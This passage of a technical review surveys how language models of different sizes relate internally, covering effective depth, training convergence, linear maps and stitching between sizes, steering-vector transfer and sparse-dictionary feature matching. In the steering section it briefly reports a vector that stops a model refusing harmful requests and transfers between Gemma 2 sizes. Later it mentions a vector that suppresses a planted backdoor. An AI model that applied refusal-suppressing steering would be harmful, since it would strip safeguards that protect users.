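- the layer where the cosine similarity turns from negative to positive
- the layer where the KL divergence between the early and final predictions, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, falls below half its maximum
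- the layer where the five most likely tokens in the early prediction first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3

The table gives their results for instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The number in brackets is the share of the model's layers.

| Model | Layers | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 22 (0.82) | 23 (0.86) |
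| 7B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 25 (0.93) | 26 (0.96) |
| 14B | 48 | 32 (0.69) | 41 (0.88) | 45 (0.96) |
| 32B | 64 | 46 (0.73) | 58 (0.92) | 60 (0.95) |

The number of effective layers more than doubles between the 1.5B and 32B models, but their share of the network stays about the same. Under truncation, the change would stay at layer 20, less than a third of the way through the 32B model. Stretching clearly describes the position of this one change better than truncation does.

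The two logit-lens measures do rise somewhat with size, mostly between the 1.5B and 7B models. Those models have the same number of layers, so depth cannot be the cause. Hu and colleagues warn that their measures are unstable. For a 1.5B model trained on the long reasoning of a larger one, the KL measure gave an effective depth of 1 on GSM8K and 24 on harder competition problems. For a 7B model specialised in mathematics, the cosine measure gave 11 on GSM8K and 16 on the other two sets of questions. The finding that the share is stable across four sizes is therefore rough, and the measures could miss a shift of 5 or 10 percentage points.

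Not every model in a family follows the pattern. In Qwen 3, Csordás and colleagues saw the usual change in the 8B and 14B models but a different arrangement in the 32B model. Its early layers seemed to work independently of one another and to collect information in the residual stream. The layers started to build on results from earlier tokens only from about layer 40 of 64. A large model can therefore organise its layers differently from smaller models in its family, and a comparison of only two sizes could easily miss this.

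The additional layers can still be useful when the share stays constant. Csordás and colleagues controlled for width across 132 models on a public leaderboard and still found that deeper models scored higher. The higher scores could come from smaller, more precise steps or from small new components that the linear maps and effective-depth measures do not detect.

### How early the layers settle in training

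In 2024, Diehl Martinez and colleagues studied how quickly five Pythia models, from 70M to 2.8B parameters, approach their final state during training. They recorded what each attention and MLP step adds to the residual stream and used linear CKA to compare each checkpoint with that model's last checkpoint.

After 20 percent of training, the 2.8B model's MLP outputs had an average CKA similarity of 0.8 with their final state, and its attention outputs averaged 0.7. In the 70M and 160M models, both averaged about 0.5. The larger models also approached their final state more steadily. Early layers settled first at every size, so the difference came mainly from later layers, which settled early in training in the large models but only towards the end in the small ones.

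Diehl Martinez and colleagues connect this to the effective rank of the matrices that write to the residual stream. If σ₁, σ₂, … are a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along different directions, and p_k is each value's share of their sum, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

A matrix with 100 equal singular values has an effective rank of 100, and one with a single dominant value has an effective rank close to 1. Dividing this by the number of dimensions the matrix reads from gives the proportion of dimensions used, which can be compared across models of different widths. Larger models used a slightly higher proportion. This proportion levelled off early in large models but kept falling in small ones.

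Within each model, the attention layers that settled early tended to be those with a high effective rank. The correlation between these two yes-or-no properties was 1.00 in the 70M model and 0.73 in the 2.8B model. For MLP layers it was weaker, at 0.63 and 0.11 respectively. The perfect correlation in the 70M model means little because that model has only six layers. Both properties also depend on cut-offs that Diehl Martinez and colleagues chose, and they describe the link as purely correlational.

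Another possible cause is the peak learning rate, which for the 70M model is about six times that of the 2.8B, so the smaller model's parameters could keep moving for longer. The massive activations of big Pythia models could also make CKA high early on. Bias from width is a less likely cause, at least if CKA was computed on all of the roughly 2 million tokens in the evaluated training batch.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) tracks the 70M, 160M and 410M Pythia models through training with a method that builds a dictionary from activations the model produced on particular tokens. If a layer's representation is stable, its dictionary should stay the same as training continues. This happened only in the first two layers, and only in the last third of training. The result confirms that early layers settle first, but it also suggests that a high CKA can hide continuing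 changes in unusual activations, which a dictionary also has to cover. The study included no model above 410M, so it cannot show whether the later layers of large models settle by this stricter test.

Van der Wal and colleagues found hardly any difference between sizes from 14M to 410M. They measured the angle by which the information for a task, such as part-of-speech tagging, shifts between checkpoints. At every size, the angle grew until about step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000 and then shrank to about 20 degrees by the end of training. These models cover only the lower part of the range that Diehl Martinez and colleagues studied, and the measure covers only the directions that matter for a few tasks. Larger models may settle earlier overall even if this kind of linguistic information changes on the same schedule at every size.

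These studies do not test the undertraining hypothesis directly, because each compares a model only with itself. If a large model is already close to its final state after a fifth of its training, its later checkpoints will all have similar scores against a small model. A test could then find a clear match with an earlier stage only in the first fifth.

### Models with equal perplexity

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing undertraining, though it compares predictions. It takes checkpoints of six OPT models, from 125M to 175B parameters, and compares them at equal perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. A large model reaches a given perplexity earlier in training than a small one, so the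 comparison pairs a small model with a less trained large one.

Xia and colleagues sorted about 100,000 tokens, each with its context, by whether a model's perplexity on them was falling, rising or flat after the first 10 percent of training. The flat ones were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation, which the model had already learned. Tokens that were flat for the 1.3B model were also flat for larger models, but smaller models were still improving on many of the tokens that were flat for the 175B model. The 1.3B model got worse at predicting some tokens as it trained. Larger models also got worse at predicting these tokens at first, but then improved.

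When Xia and colleagues plotted these results against overall perplexity instead of the amount of computation, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped. They also measured accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks, giving the models two worked examples before each question. Larger models were more accurate after the same number of training tokens, and smaller models were mostly more accurate after the same amount of computation, but models with the same perplexity were about equally accurate regardless of size. They conclude that language models of different sizes learn the same things in the same order.

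One exception was the tokens on which the 1.3B model got worse, where only the larger models' curves overlapped. To find others, Xia and colleagues generated text to which small models assign a higher probability than large ones do. At each step they subtracted the 30B model's next-token probabilities from the 125M model's, removed the negative values and chose the next token from the rest. The resulting text was grammatical but odd, for example opening with "Fortunately" and then giving bad news.

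The 125M model kept getting better throughout training at predicting text chosen to separate it from the 30B model. The 1.3B model improved at first but then got worse, and with enough training the larger models also assigned this text lower probabilities. In this respect the finished 125M model resembles an early stage of a larger one. But models of different sizes assigned different probabilities to these texts even at equal overall perplexity, so a small model is not simply an unfinished large one. The ordering by size also held for the OPT models that took no part in generating the text and for GPT-Neo, another family. This is stronger evidence than the difference between the 125M and 30B models, since the text was chosen to separate those two.

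*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) extends the result to other kinds of models. It compares the probabilities that checkpoints of Pythia, GPT-2 and other models assign to words, and reports that models go through the same phases of behaviour during training regardless of size. Both this paper and the OPT study measure predictions, so neither shows that a finished small model and a half-trained large one have similar internal representations.

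The Pythia checkpoints could be used to test directly whether a small model resembles an undertrained large one. A researcher could compare the finished 410M model with each checkpoint of the 6.9B model, pairing layers by relative depth and calibrating the similarity scores. If the small model does resemble an undertrained large one, similarity should peak near the checkpoint where the 6.9B model has the same perplexity as the 410M model, then decline. If similarity did not decline, the large model would have added to what it shares with the small one instead of replacing it.

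Training lowers the learning rate towards the end, so the weights of a finished small model have already been through a stage of small updates, while those of a large model halfway through training are still changing in large steps. This alone would make the two models somewhat dissimilar. The comparison also needs a baseline from models of the same size. The ITDA study found that separate runs of GPT-2 small were more similar to each other than to runs of GPT-2 medium, so even the best-matching checkpoint of a larger model may resemble a small model less than a second small model does.

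## Translating between sizes with linear maps

Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 14B, which show how well the smaller model's activations predict the larger model's, but not whether the larger model can use the predictions. Two studies from 2025 tested this by inserting translated activations and directions into the larger model. Single directions often kept their effect after translation, but whole activations lost much of the information the larger model needs.

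### What an affine map tests

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. If h_A and h_B are the residual streams of a small model A and a larger model B at the same token, a map from A to B uses the M and b that make

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

as accurate as possible across all tokens. The map can rotate, stretch and mix directions, but it can't build a new feature out of old ones, such as one that is active only when two others are. If it predicts well, A already represents the information in linear form.

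Mapping from a small model to a large one tests something different from mapping the other way. If the small model's representation space is contained in the large model's, a linear map from large to small should lose little, but a map from small to large would still miss whatever only the large model represents.

Reconstruction error is one of three standards researchers use to judge these maps. It is the share of B's variance that the map misses, so, as with the Qwen maps, it hardly reflects low-variance directions. The error can also be low when two models organise information differently. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a network with enough nonlinear features, even random ones, allows a linear readout of almost any smooth function of the input. An untrained small model would again be a useful baseline.

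Stitching is more demanding, because B's later layers have to make their predictions from A's translated activations. Researchers judge the hybrid by its next-token loss, but the result depends on how they train the map. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares maps trained on the hybrid's loss with maps fitted directly to B's activations. Maps trained on the hybrid's loss can produce activations unlike any that B normally computes and still get the right output, which makes distant layers look similar. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) also cites experiments by Smith and colleagues in which stitching succeeded between images and birdsong, and even from randomly generated clusters of vectors.

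The third standard is whether an intervention, such as adding a steering vector, keeps its effect after translation. A steering vector is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to the residual stream, for example by making the model answer in French. If the translated vector has the same effect in B, then B uses that direction in a similar way. This tests one direction at a time, so it can succeed even if most of the two spaces do not match.

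### The limit set by width

A linear map from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M goes from width 512 to width 768. Its matrix has 512 columns, and every output is a combination of those columns plus a fixed vector b. The outputs therefore vary along at most 512 independent directions, which leaves at least 256 in the larger model along which they cannot vary. This minimum is also 256 for GPT-2 small to medium (widths 768 and 1,024), and it is 1,280 for Gemma 2 2B to 9B (widths 2,304 and 3,584).

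The cost depends on how much variance those directions hold. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along the 160M model's principal directions, any map from the 70M model misses at least this share of the total:

(λ₅₁₃ + … + λ₇₆₈) / (λ₁ + … + λ₇₆₈)

The unavoidable error is one third if the variances are equal, but only about 6 percent if the k-th variance is proportional to 1/k. Real activations concentrate their variance in a few directions, so the error is probably small. Under superposition, features overlap and most would have some component that the map can reproduce, so the error does not mean that 256 features are lost.

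### Stitching Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested one pair of models from each of these families:

1. They picked a layer of the small model, halfway through Pythia 70M and GPT-2 small and about three quarters of the way through Gemma 2 2B.
2. They chose the layer of the larger model with the highest SVCCA score against it.
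3. They trained a map up and a map down together on 180,000 samples of web text. The training loss added the squared errors of both maps to the squared errors of two round trips, up and back down and down and back up.
4. They ran the stitched models on 1,000 new samples and compared the next-token loss with that of the originals.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each model's activations to the directions with the most variance, which removes noise. It then finds the combinations of one model's directions that correlate most strongly with combinations of the other's across tokens, and averages those correlations.

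Layer 3 of the smaller Pythia model was paired with layer 4 of the larger one, layer 6 with layer 10 in GPT-2, and layer 20 with layer 33 in Gemma 2. If larger models were stretched versions of smaller ones, the matching layers in the larger models would be 6, 12 and 32. The Gemma 2 pair fits this well and the GPT-2 pair fits roughly, but the Pythia pair is closer to what we would expect if the smaller model were a truncated version of the larger one, with layer 3 matching layer 3.

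The table gives next-token losses. The last column is the large model's loss after its own activations are mapped to the small model's space and back.

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large, round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

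Chen and colleagues say the stitched models perform close to the originals' level, limited by the weaker model. This is true of GPT-2, where the small-into-large hybrid does as well as GPT-2 small. The other two hybrids do worse than the small model alone, so the large model's later layers cannot use everything the small model had computed. In Pythia, the hybrid's loss is 0.85 higher than the 160M model's, which means it gives the correct token less than half the probability, on a geometric average. Still, all these losses are far below 10.8, the loss from treating 50,000 tokens as equally likely, so the translation clearly preserves a lot of usable information.

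The round trip shows that the difference in width causes less than half of the rise in loss from stitching. It uses the same map up, so its outputs lie in the same 512 directions, but it raises the loss of Pythia 160M by only 0.15. The other 0.70 of the rise from stitching occurs because the small model's activations map to the wrong values along those directions. In Gemma 2, the round trip raises the loss by 0.30, and stitching from the small model raises it by 0.92.

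In all three pairs, mapping from the large model to the small one raised the receiving model's loss less than mapping from small to large. The difference was largest in Gemma 2, where the increases were 0.21 and 0.92. We would expect this if the small model's space sits mostly inside the large one's, but even the large-to-small map loses some information. The comparison is rough because the large-into-small hybrid starts with the better model's early layers.

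### Dictionaries, probes and kinds of feature

Chen and colleagues also translated whole sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from the small model to the large one. One map takes an activation from the large model into the small model's space, the small model's SAE reconstructs it, and a second map takes the reconstruction back to the large model's space. Because both maps are affine, this is equivalent to a new SAE for the large model, in which each dictionary direction d becomes M d, where M is the matrix of the second map.

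The translated dictionaries worked poorly without further training. They left 0.52 of the variance unexplained in Pythia, 0.39 in GPT-2 and 0.42 in Gemma 2, compared with 0.17, 0.11 and 0.21 for the original SAEs in their own models. Putting the reconstructed activations back into Pythia 160M raised its next-token loss by 2.16. This is partly because of the width limit, since a translated dictionary can only detect and write to directions the linear map can reach.

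The translated dictionaries were much better as a starting point for training. An SAE for Pythia 160M that started from the translated dictionary needed 30 to 50 percent less computation to explain about 90 percent of the variance than one that started from random values, even after counting the computation used to train the maps, which is about 1 percent of a full SAE run. But this saving assumes that an SAE for the small model already exists. Training one for Pythia 70M took about 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, more than the 6 × 10¹⁶ in half of a full run on the 160M model, so someone who needs only the larger dictionary would save no computation. The saving also shrinks as training continues, and for small dictionaries it is less than the computation the maps require.

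Probes, the simple classifiers that read a concept from activations, transferred more easily. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on all coordinates of Pythia 70M's activations was about as accurate on translated activations from the 160M model as a probe trained on the 160M model. Probes that used only a few SAE features also beat chance on most datasets. They were bad at identifying programming languages and human languages, but retraining them on the same features fixed this, so the translation had kept the information but changed how strongly the features responded.

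Probes and steering vectors need different translation rules. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the constant cancels and the vector v becomes M v. A probe w computes the score w·h_A. To use it on the larger model, one first translates that model's activation down with a matrix N and a constant c:

w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The probe therefore becomes Nᵀw. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) derives both rules and notes that they give the same direction if the map is a rotation. Otherwise, the direction that best detects a concept in the larger model may differ from the one that best produces it.

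Chen and colleagues tested which features transfer between models by having a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. They called a feature structural if it was active on all six versions of a sentence, and semantic if it was not. They then correlated each feature's contribution to the next token in one GPT-2 model with its contribution in the other. Structural features mostly transferred well. Semantic features varied more, with many transferring very well and many very badly.

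Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific semantic features. However, structural features are active more often, almost by definition, and a map trained on squared error learns frequent patterns best, so frequency alone could explain why structural features transfer better. Comparing structural and semantic features that are equally frequent would distinguish between these explanations.

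Some features with known functions also kept them after translation. Two features in GPT-2 small that regulate the model's confidence kept their characteristic properties in GPT-2 medium. Another feature turns off a later attention head by directing the head's attention to the start of the text. It did the same in GPT-2 medium but could also turn attention on, which Chen and colleagues could not explain.

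### Steering Gemma 2 into other languages

Chen and colleagues tested steering on the two Gemma 2 models with 20 European languages. They computed each steering vector from the difference between average activations on text in the target language and in English, then counted how many of 163 English prompts the model answered in the target language. The table gives some of the results for the 9B model.

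| Language | 9B model's own vector | Vector translated from 2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

Across all 20 languages, the model's own vectors worked on 32 percent of prompts and the translated ones on 22 percent, but the languages were split between those that transferred almost fully and those that hardly transferred at all. The French and Italian results show that a model's own vector can be a poor standard of comparison.

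Transfer tended to work better for languages that are common in OpenWebText, the collection of mostly English web pages used to train the maps. The map could get Greek wrong with little increase in squared error, so the failure on Greek may come from the map rather than the models. Fitting the map on text with more Greek would test this. Steering towards particular answer formats also transferred weakly. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is because the maps were not trained on the special markers used in chat prompts.

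### The universal-basis hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer an explanation for why such maps exist. They propose that models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer draw on one universal set of features, whatever their size. If u is an input's position in the universal space, then each model stores a linear projection of it:

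h_A = P_A u + b_A

h_B = P_B u + b_B

Solving the first equation for u and substituting the result into the second gives an affine map from A to B with matrix P_B P_A⁺, where P_A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P_A.

An accurate map from A to B requires A to preserve nearly everything about u that B preserves, and this derivation omits that condition. Bello and colleagues assume that the universal space has more dimensions than either model, so A cannot preserve all of u. If u has three independent coordinates, and A stores only the first while B stores the first two, then no map can predict B's second coordinate from A, even though both models use the same universal basis.

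Their direct evidence for a universal basis is weak. They took SAE dictionaries of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and used least squares to predict each direction in the 2B dictionary from the direction with the same number in the 9B dictionary. The total error was about 114, much lower than for random matrices. But feature numbering is arbitrary in separately trained SAEs, so there is no reason to expect feature 500 in one to match feature 500 in the other.

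The error is also close to what chance would produce. If every dictionary direction has length 1, as is usual, the 2B dictionary has a total norm of √16,384 = 128. A regression on 3,584 unrelated columns explains 3,584/16,384, or 22 percent, of the squared norm by chance, which leaves an error of about 113. The random matrices probably had a larger error because their entries were larger.

The steering experiments are more informative. Bello and colleagues trained a map from layer 20 of the 2B model to layer 20 of the 9B model on 10 million tokens. They tested three kinds of steering:

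- **Style and topic.** Vectors for writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French had the intended effect in the 9B model. They worked better when the map started from SAE features instead of ordinary activations.
- **Refusal.** A vector that stops the model from refusing harmful requests worked about as well after translation as one computed in the target model, both from 2B to 9B and from 9B to 2B. Each score is an average over 15 responses, as rated by GPT-4.1.
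- **Multiple-choice answers.** On 13 sets of questions about traits such as narcissism and openness, they compared the 9B model's preference for one answer over the other under its own vector and under the translated one. The average correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

These correlations overstate how well steering transfers, and they are not success rates. Bello and colleagues calculated them across questions at each steering strength. An answer that is much more likely than the alternatives before steering will usually remain so afterwards, so even two vectors with no effect would give a correlation of 1. Correlating the changes from the unsteered model would be a better test. The paper's formula for translating a vector also adds the map's constant, which should cancel, so every translated vector contains the same extra component.

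### A universal basis or a few shared directions

None of these results requires a universal basis. Steering can work as long as the vector lies in the part of the two spaces that the map translates accurately, and minimising squared error tends to make the map most accurate in high-variance directions. Steering also seems to be an easy test, because it worked when Bello and colleagues paired layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 20 of the 9B. Those layers are 77 percent and 48 percent of the way through their models, and Chen and colleagues' search had paired layer 20 of the 2B with layer 33 of the 9B.

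*VERS* (2026) translated a single direction between model sizes more successfully than whole activations. It used linear maps to carry a steering vector from Qwen3 1.7B to larger Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. The vector shortened the models' reasoning and reduced their expressions of doubt at every size, although the steering strength needed tuning for each model. The study also translated activations from two larger models into the 1.7B model's space, where one network described them in words and another rebuilt them from the description. The rebuilt activations explained only 33 to 39 percent of the variance, compared with 63 percent for the 1.7B model's own activations, and the descriptions contained little specific to the larger models.

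*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a more limited kind of sharing, in which a low-rank map between small subspaces is enough to transfer a capability. The transfers worked across model sizes and several architectures, but much less well into older or weaker models, which may lack the directions the capability depends on.

However, the shared directions may not be the ones with the most variance. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained steering vectors to improve a model's reasoning. Only 1 to 2 percent of their squared length was in the top tenth of principal directions, compared with 10 percent for a random vector. Restricting the vectors to the top 30 percent of directions removed the benefit. Chen's and Bello's vectors came from average activations, while these were trained, so the two kinds may behave differently.

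To separate these explanations, a researcher could split each steering vector into the part within the small model's top k principal directions and the remainder, translate both, scale them to the same length and add each to the larger model. If only the first part worked, a few shared high-variance directions would explain the results. If the remainder also worked for many unrelated behaviours, a broader shared basis would be more plausible. The researcher could also test random vectors with the same spread of variance, and vectors for other behaviours, to measure how much of the effect any translated vector produces. On current evidence, models in a family probably share a subspace large enough for many common concepts, but its size is unknown.

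### What a shared family adds

Kotama and colleagues stitched Pythia 6.9B to a 7-billion-parameter model from RWKV, a family of recurrent models that don't use attention. The conditions were favourable because both models have 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and the same tokenizer, and both were first trained on the Pile. Affine maps from RWKV to Pythia explained 49 percent of the variance, and maps in the other direction explained 54 percent.

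Running five layers of Pythia and then 27 layers of RWKV, joined by an affine map fitted to Wikipedia text, gave a loss on that text about 0.65 higher than RWKV alone. The reverse order gave a loss at least 1.76 higher than Pythia alone. In Chen and colleagues' small-into-large hybrids, the loss rose by between 0.31 and 0.92, despite the difference in width. The comparison is rough because the texts and layers differ, but it suggests that a shared family helps and that part of the benefit comes from the shared data and tokenizer. Neither study shows how much of the benefit would remain without a shared tokenizer.

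### From small-model findings to large models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw on this research to argue that governments should require AI companies to release a small "analog" of each of their most advanced models, with 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters. Outside researchers could develop safety methods on the analog, and the company would then apply them to the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that this will work because models converge as they grow, so interventions found in small models naturally map onto larger ones.

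Convergence among models of 100 billion parameters would not show how well a 1-billion-parameter model represents them. If large models resemble each other more than small ones do, as Huh and colleagues propose, a small model is the least likely to resemble a large one.

The direct evidence from steering is a better argument but covers a narrower range. Upadhyay and colleagues cite a study led by Oozeer, also an author of the position paper. In that study, a vector from Qwen 0.5B cut the trigger rate of a planted backdoor from nearly 100 percent to below 5 percent in Qwen 1.5B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. However, the study mainly used nonlinear maps, and Bello and colleagues note that its affine maps had mixed or negative results. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite Lee and colleagues for steering Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models. They describe token embeddings as nearly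 identical in shape from 1B to 70B, but this is not true of the input tables of the larger Llama 3 models.

In these examples the large model is three to eight times the size of the small one, whereas an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its original. *VERS* reaches a ratio of about 138 in total parameters, though the largest Qwen3 model uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token. The success of *VERS* makes transfer over such gaps more plausible, but only for one behaviour, which the 1.7B model already had. If a behaviour appears only in large models, there is no direction for it to find in a small one. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for more testing.

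Their proposed analog might be more like the large model than ordinary members of a family are like each other, because it would learn from the same data and partly from the large model's outputs. But fitting a map between the two requires activations from both, and only the company would have the large model's activations. Outside researchers could propose an intervention but could not check whether it transfers.

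## Whether sparse-dictionary features recur across sizes

Chen and colleagues used linear maps to transfer sparse dictionaries from a small model to a larger one. For two pairs of models, Pythia 70M and 160M and Gemma 2 2B and 9B, researchers have instead trained a sparse autoencoder on each model separately and compared the resulting dictionaries. In each pair, some features appear in both models. Nobody knows what share of features recur, because the published scores cover only features that passed several filters, and because even two dictionaries trained on the same model differ.

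### Matching features by their activations

Researchers match the features of two models by the tokens on which they are active:

1. Train an SAE on one layer of each model.
2. Run both models on the same text and record how active every feature is on every token. The models need the same tokenizer.
3. Correlate every feature in one dictionary with every feature in the other.
4. Pair each feature with its most highly correlated partner.
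5. Filter out pairs that look unreliable.
6. Score the remaining pairs.

Let a_i be the activations of feature i in one model across all tokens, and b_j those of feature j in the other. The maximum correlation of feature i is

ρ_i = max over j of E[(a_i − μ_i)(b_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

where E is the average over tokens, and μ and σ are each feature's mean and standard deviation. This is the measure that Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used to compare Pythia with a model of a different architecture.

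Suppose a smaller model has one feature for month names, while a larger model has two, one for months in dates (three quarters of all cases) and one for months elsewhere. If features are rare and either on or off, the correlation between a feature and another that covers a fraction p of its tokens is about √p. The smaller model's feature would therefore have a correlation of about 0.87 with the feature for months in dates and 0.50 with the one for months elsewhere. The other values in the table are made up.

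| Larger model | Smaller: month names | Smaller: river names | Smaller: French text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months in dates | **0.87** | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Months elsewhere | **0.50** | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| French text | 0.00 | 0.01 | **0.70** |

Both month features in the larger model have the same best partner, month names, and no feature has river names as its best partner. A researcher can keep both month pairs (many-to-one matching) or allow each feature only one partner (one-to-one matching). One way to match one-to-one is to pair the two features with the highest correlation in the table, set them aside and repeat. This pairs months in dates with month names, then French text with French text, and finally months elsewhere with river names, at a correlation of 0.02. One-to-one matching therefore needs a minimum correlation to avoid pairing unrelated features.

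The sample of text also has to be large. Suppose two unrelated features are each active on only three tokens in the sample. If they share one of those tokens by chance, their correlation is about 0.33. With tens of thousands of candidate partners, such coincidences are common.

### Pythia 70M and 160M

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared every layer of Pythia 70M with every layer of Pythia 160M. They used EleutherAI's published dictionaries, which have 32,768 features each, and matched the features on 30,000 tokens of web text. If 16 features are active on each token, as in the dictionaries for the 70M model, the average feature is active on only about 15 of those tokens. The matches for rare features are therefore unreliable, although a sample three times as large gave similar overall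 results.

They found the best partner in the 160M model for each feature of the 70M model, then removed four kinds of pair:

- pairs with a feature that had a space, line break, punctuation mark or padding token among its five strongest examples
- pairs whose five strongest tokens had no word in common
- pairs with a correlation below 0.1
- pairs in which several features had the same partner

To score the remaining pairs, Lan and colleagues compared the features' directions rather than their activations. For each model, they built a matrix in which each row is a matched feature's direction in the dictionary, then compared the two matrices using SVCCA and RSA. This tests whether, for example, the directions for "king" and "queen" have a similar relationship in both models.

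Scores were highest between layers 1–3 of the 70M model and layers 4–7 of the 160M model, counting from 0. Apart from layer 0, almost every pair of layers scored higher than at least 99 percent of random pairings of the same features. Lan and colleagues also scored groups of features that respond to words for one concept. The table gives their results for layer 3 of the 70M model and layer 5 of the 160M.

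| Concept | Feature pairs | SVCCA | SVCCA, random pairing | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

RSA averaged 0.00 for random pairings, so its scores are also better than chance, but most are low. SVCCA can be high if one set of directions is a stretched version of the other, while RSA is high only if the distances between features are in the same order. A linear map can therefore align the two models' country features quite well, but two countries that are close together in one model are not much more likely to be close together in the other.

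The groups also contain many features for single words. The most frequent word among the 160M model's emotion features was "free", followed by "pain". Features for single words are easy to match between models with the same tokenizer, so these results may not extend to more abstract features.

### Scores computed after filtering

The SVCCA scores describe only the feature pairs that remain after filtering. For layer 3 of the 70M model and layer 5 of the 160M model, removing features for punctuation and similar tokens reduced the 32,768 pairs to 8,170, and removing shared partners left 4,796, or 15 percent of the original number. Across all pairs of layers, filtering kept 6 to 23 percent of the feature pairs. Lan and colleagues put the share at 20 to 30 percent for published dictionaries.

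Suppose 15 percent of the features in one model have an exact counterpart in the other, and the rest have none. A perfect filter would keep only those 15 percent, and the score would be 1, just as it would if 90 percent had a counterpart. Comparing the score with random pairings does not distinguish the two cases, because shuffling the pairs lowers the score in both.

Filtering out some feature pairs can greatly change the score. Lan and colleagues trained two dictionaries from different random seeds on a small one-layer model of children's stories. SVCCA was 0.73 for many-to-one pairs and rose to 0.94 after they removed features for full stops and padding. In Pythia, removing pairs that shared a partner raised the score for one pair of layers from 0.03 to 0.35. Lan and colleagues think both kinds of pair add noise, because a feature that is strongest on a full stop may carry information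 about the whole sentence, which makes it hard to match by its tokens.

The share of pairs kept doesn't measure the share of features that recur either. The filter removes a feature for commas even though both models may well have one, and it can keep a pair with a correlation just above 0.1 and one word in common.

The share of pairs kept also depends heavily on the dictionaries. When Lan and colleagues used dictionaries they had trained themselves, only 2 to 4 percent of pairs remained. They attribute this to shorter training, on 100 million tokens compared with about 8 billion for EleutherAI's dictionaries. The training text and the number of active features per token also differed. The Pythia models were the same, so the roughly tenfold change in the share kept came from the dictionaries alone.

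As a control, Lan and colleagues randomized all of Pythia 70M's parameters except the embedding table, trained dictionaries on the result, and compared them with dictionaries for the trained 70M model. About 1 percent of pairs remained, and SVCCA and RSA were both very low. This suggests that the matches between trained models do not come only from patterns in the text. However, these dictionaries were also trained on just 100 million tokens, so the 1 percent should be compared with 2 to 4 percent, not with 20 to 30. The control also pairs a random model with a trained one. Lan and colleagues did not test two random models of different sizes with trained embedding tables, which might share many features for individual tokens.

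### Gemma 2 2B and 9B

Two studies compared Gemma 2 2B and 9B using Google's published dictionaries. Lan and colleagues compared layer 11 of the 2B model with layer 21 of the 9B and obtained an SVCCA score of 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings, and an RSA score of 0.195, against 0.0004. *Semantic Convergence* used nearly the same method on layers spread over both networks. Its best SVCCA score was 0.73, against 0.005 to 0.034 for random pairings, and its best RSA score was 0.22. Allowing several features to share a partner lowered the best SVCCA score slightly, to 0.69.

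Lan and colleagues compared features from layer 12 of the first-generation Gemma 2B and its instruction-tuned version, and found an SVCCA score of 0.84 and an RSA score of 0.25, with about half of the pairs kept. The matched features of Gemma 2 2B and 9B are therefore arranged almost as similarly as those of a model and its fine-tuned version. But *Semantic Convergence* does not report how many pairs it kept, so its scores could describe a small part of each dictionary.

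Features can be active on the same tokens without having similarly arranged directions. In *Semantic Convergence*, activation correlations were highest between layer 2 of both models, layer 6 of both models, and layer 22 of one model and layer 39 of the other, both near the end. SVCCA scores were lowest near the input and at the end. The early features probably respond to particular tokens, which makes them easy to match. Their directions would depend on how each model arranges its token vectors, and Lee and colleagues found that the embedding tables of the Gemma 2 models have quite different broad layouts. This may explain the early layers' low SVCCA scores.

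*Semantic Convergence* also combined pairs of concepts. Features for emotions and time together scored 0.62, and features for nature and people 0.63, while random pairings scored 0.13 and 0.17. Countries and people scored 0.03, below the 0.13 for random pairings. The paper suggests that the models rarely group these two concepts during training, but that would not explain a score below chance. More likely, SVCCA is unstable on small groups of features.

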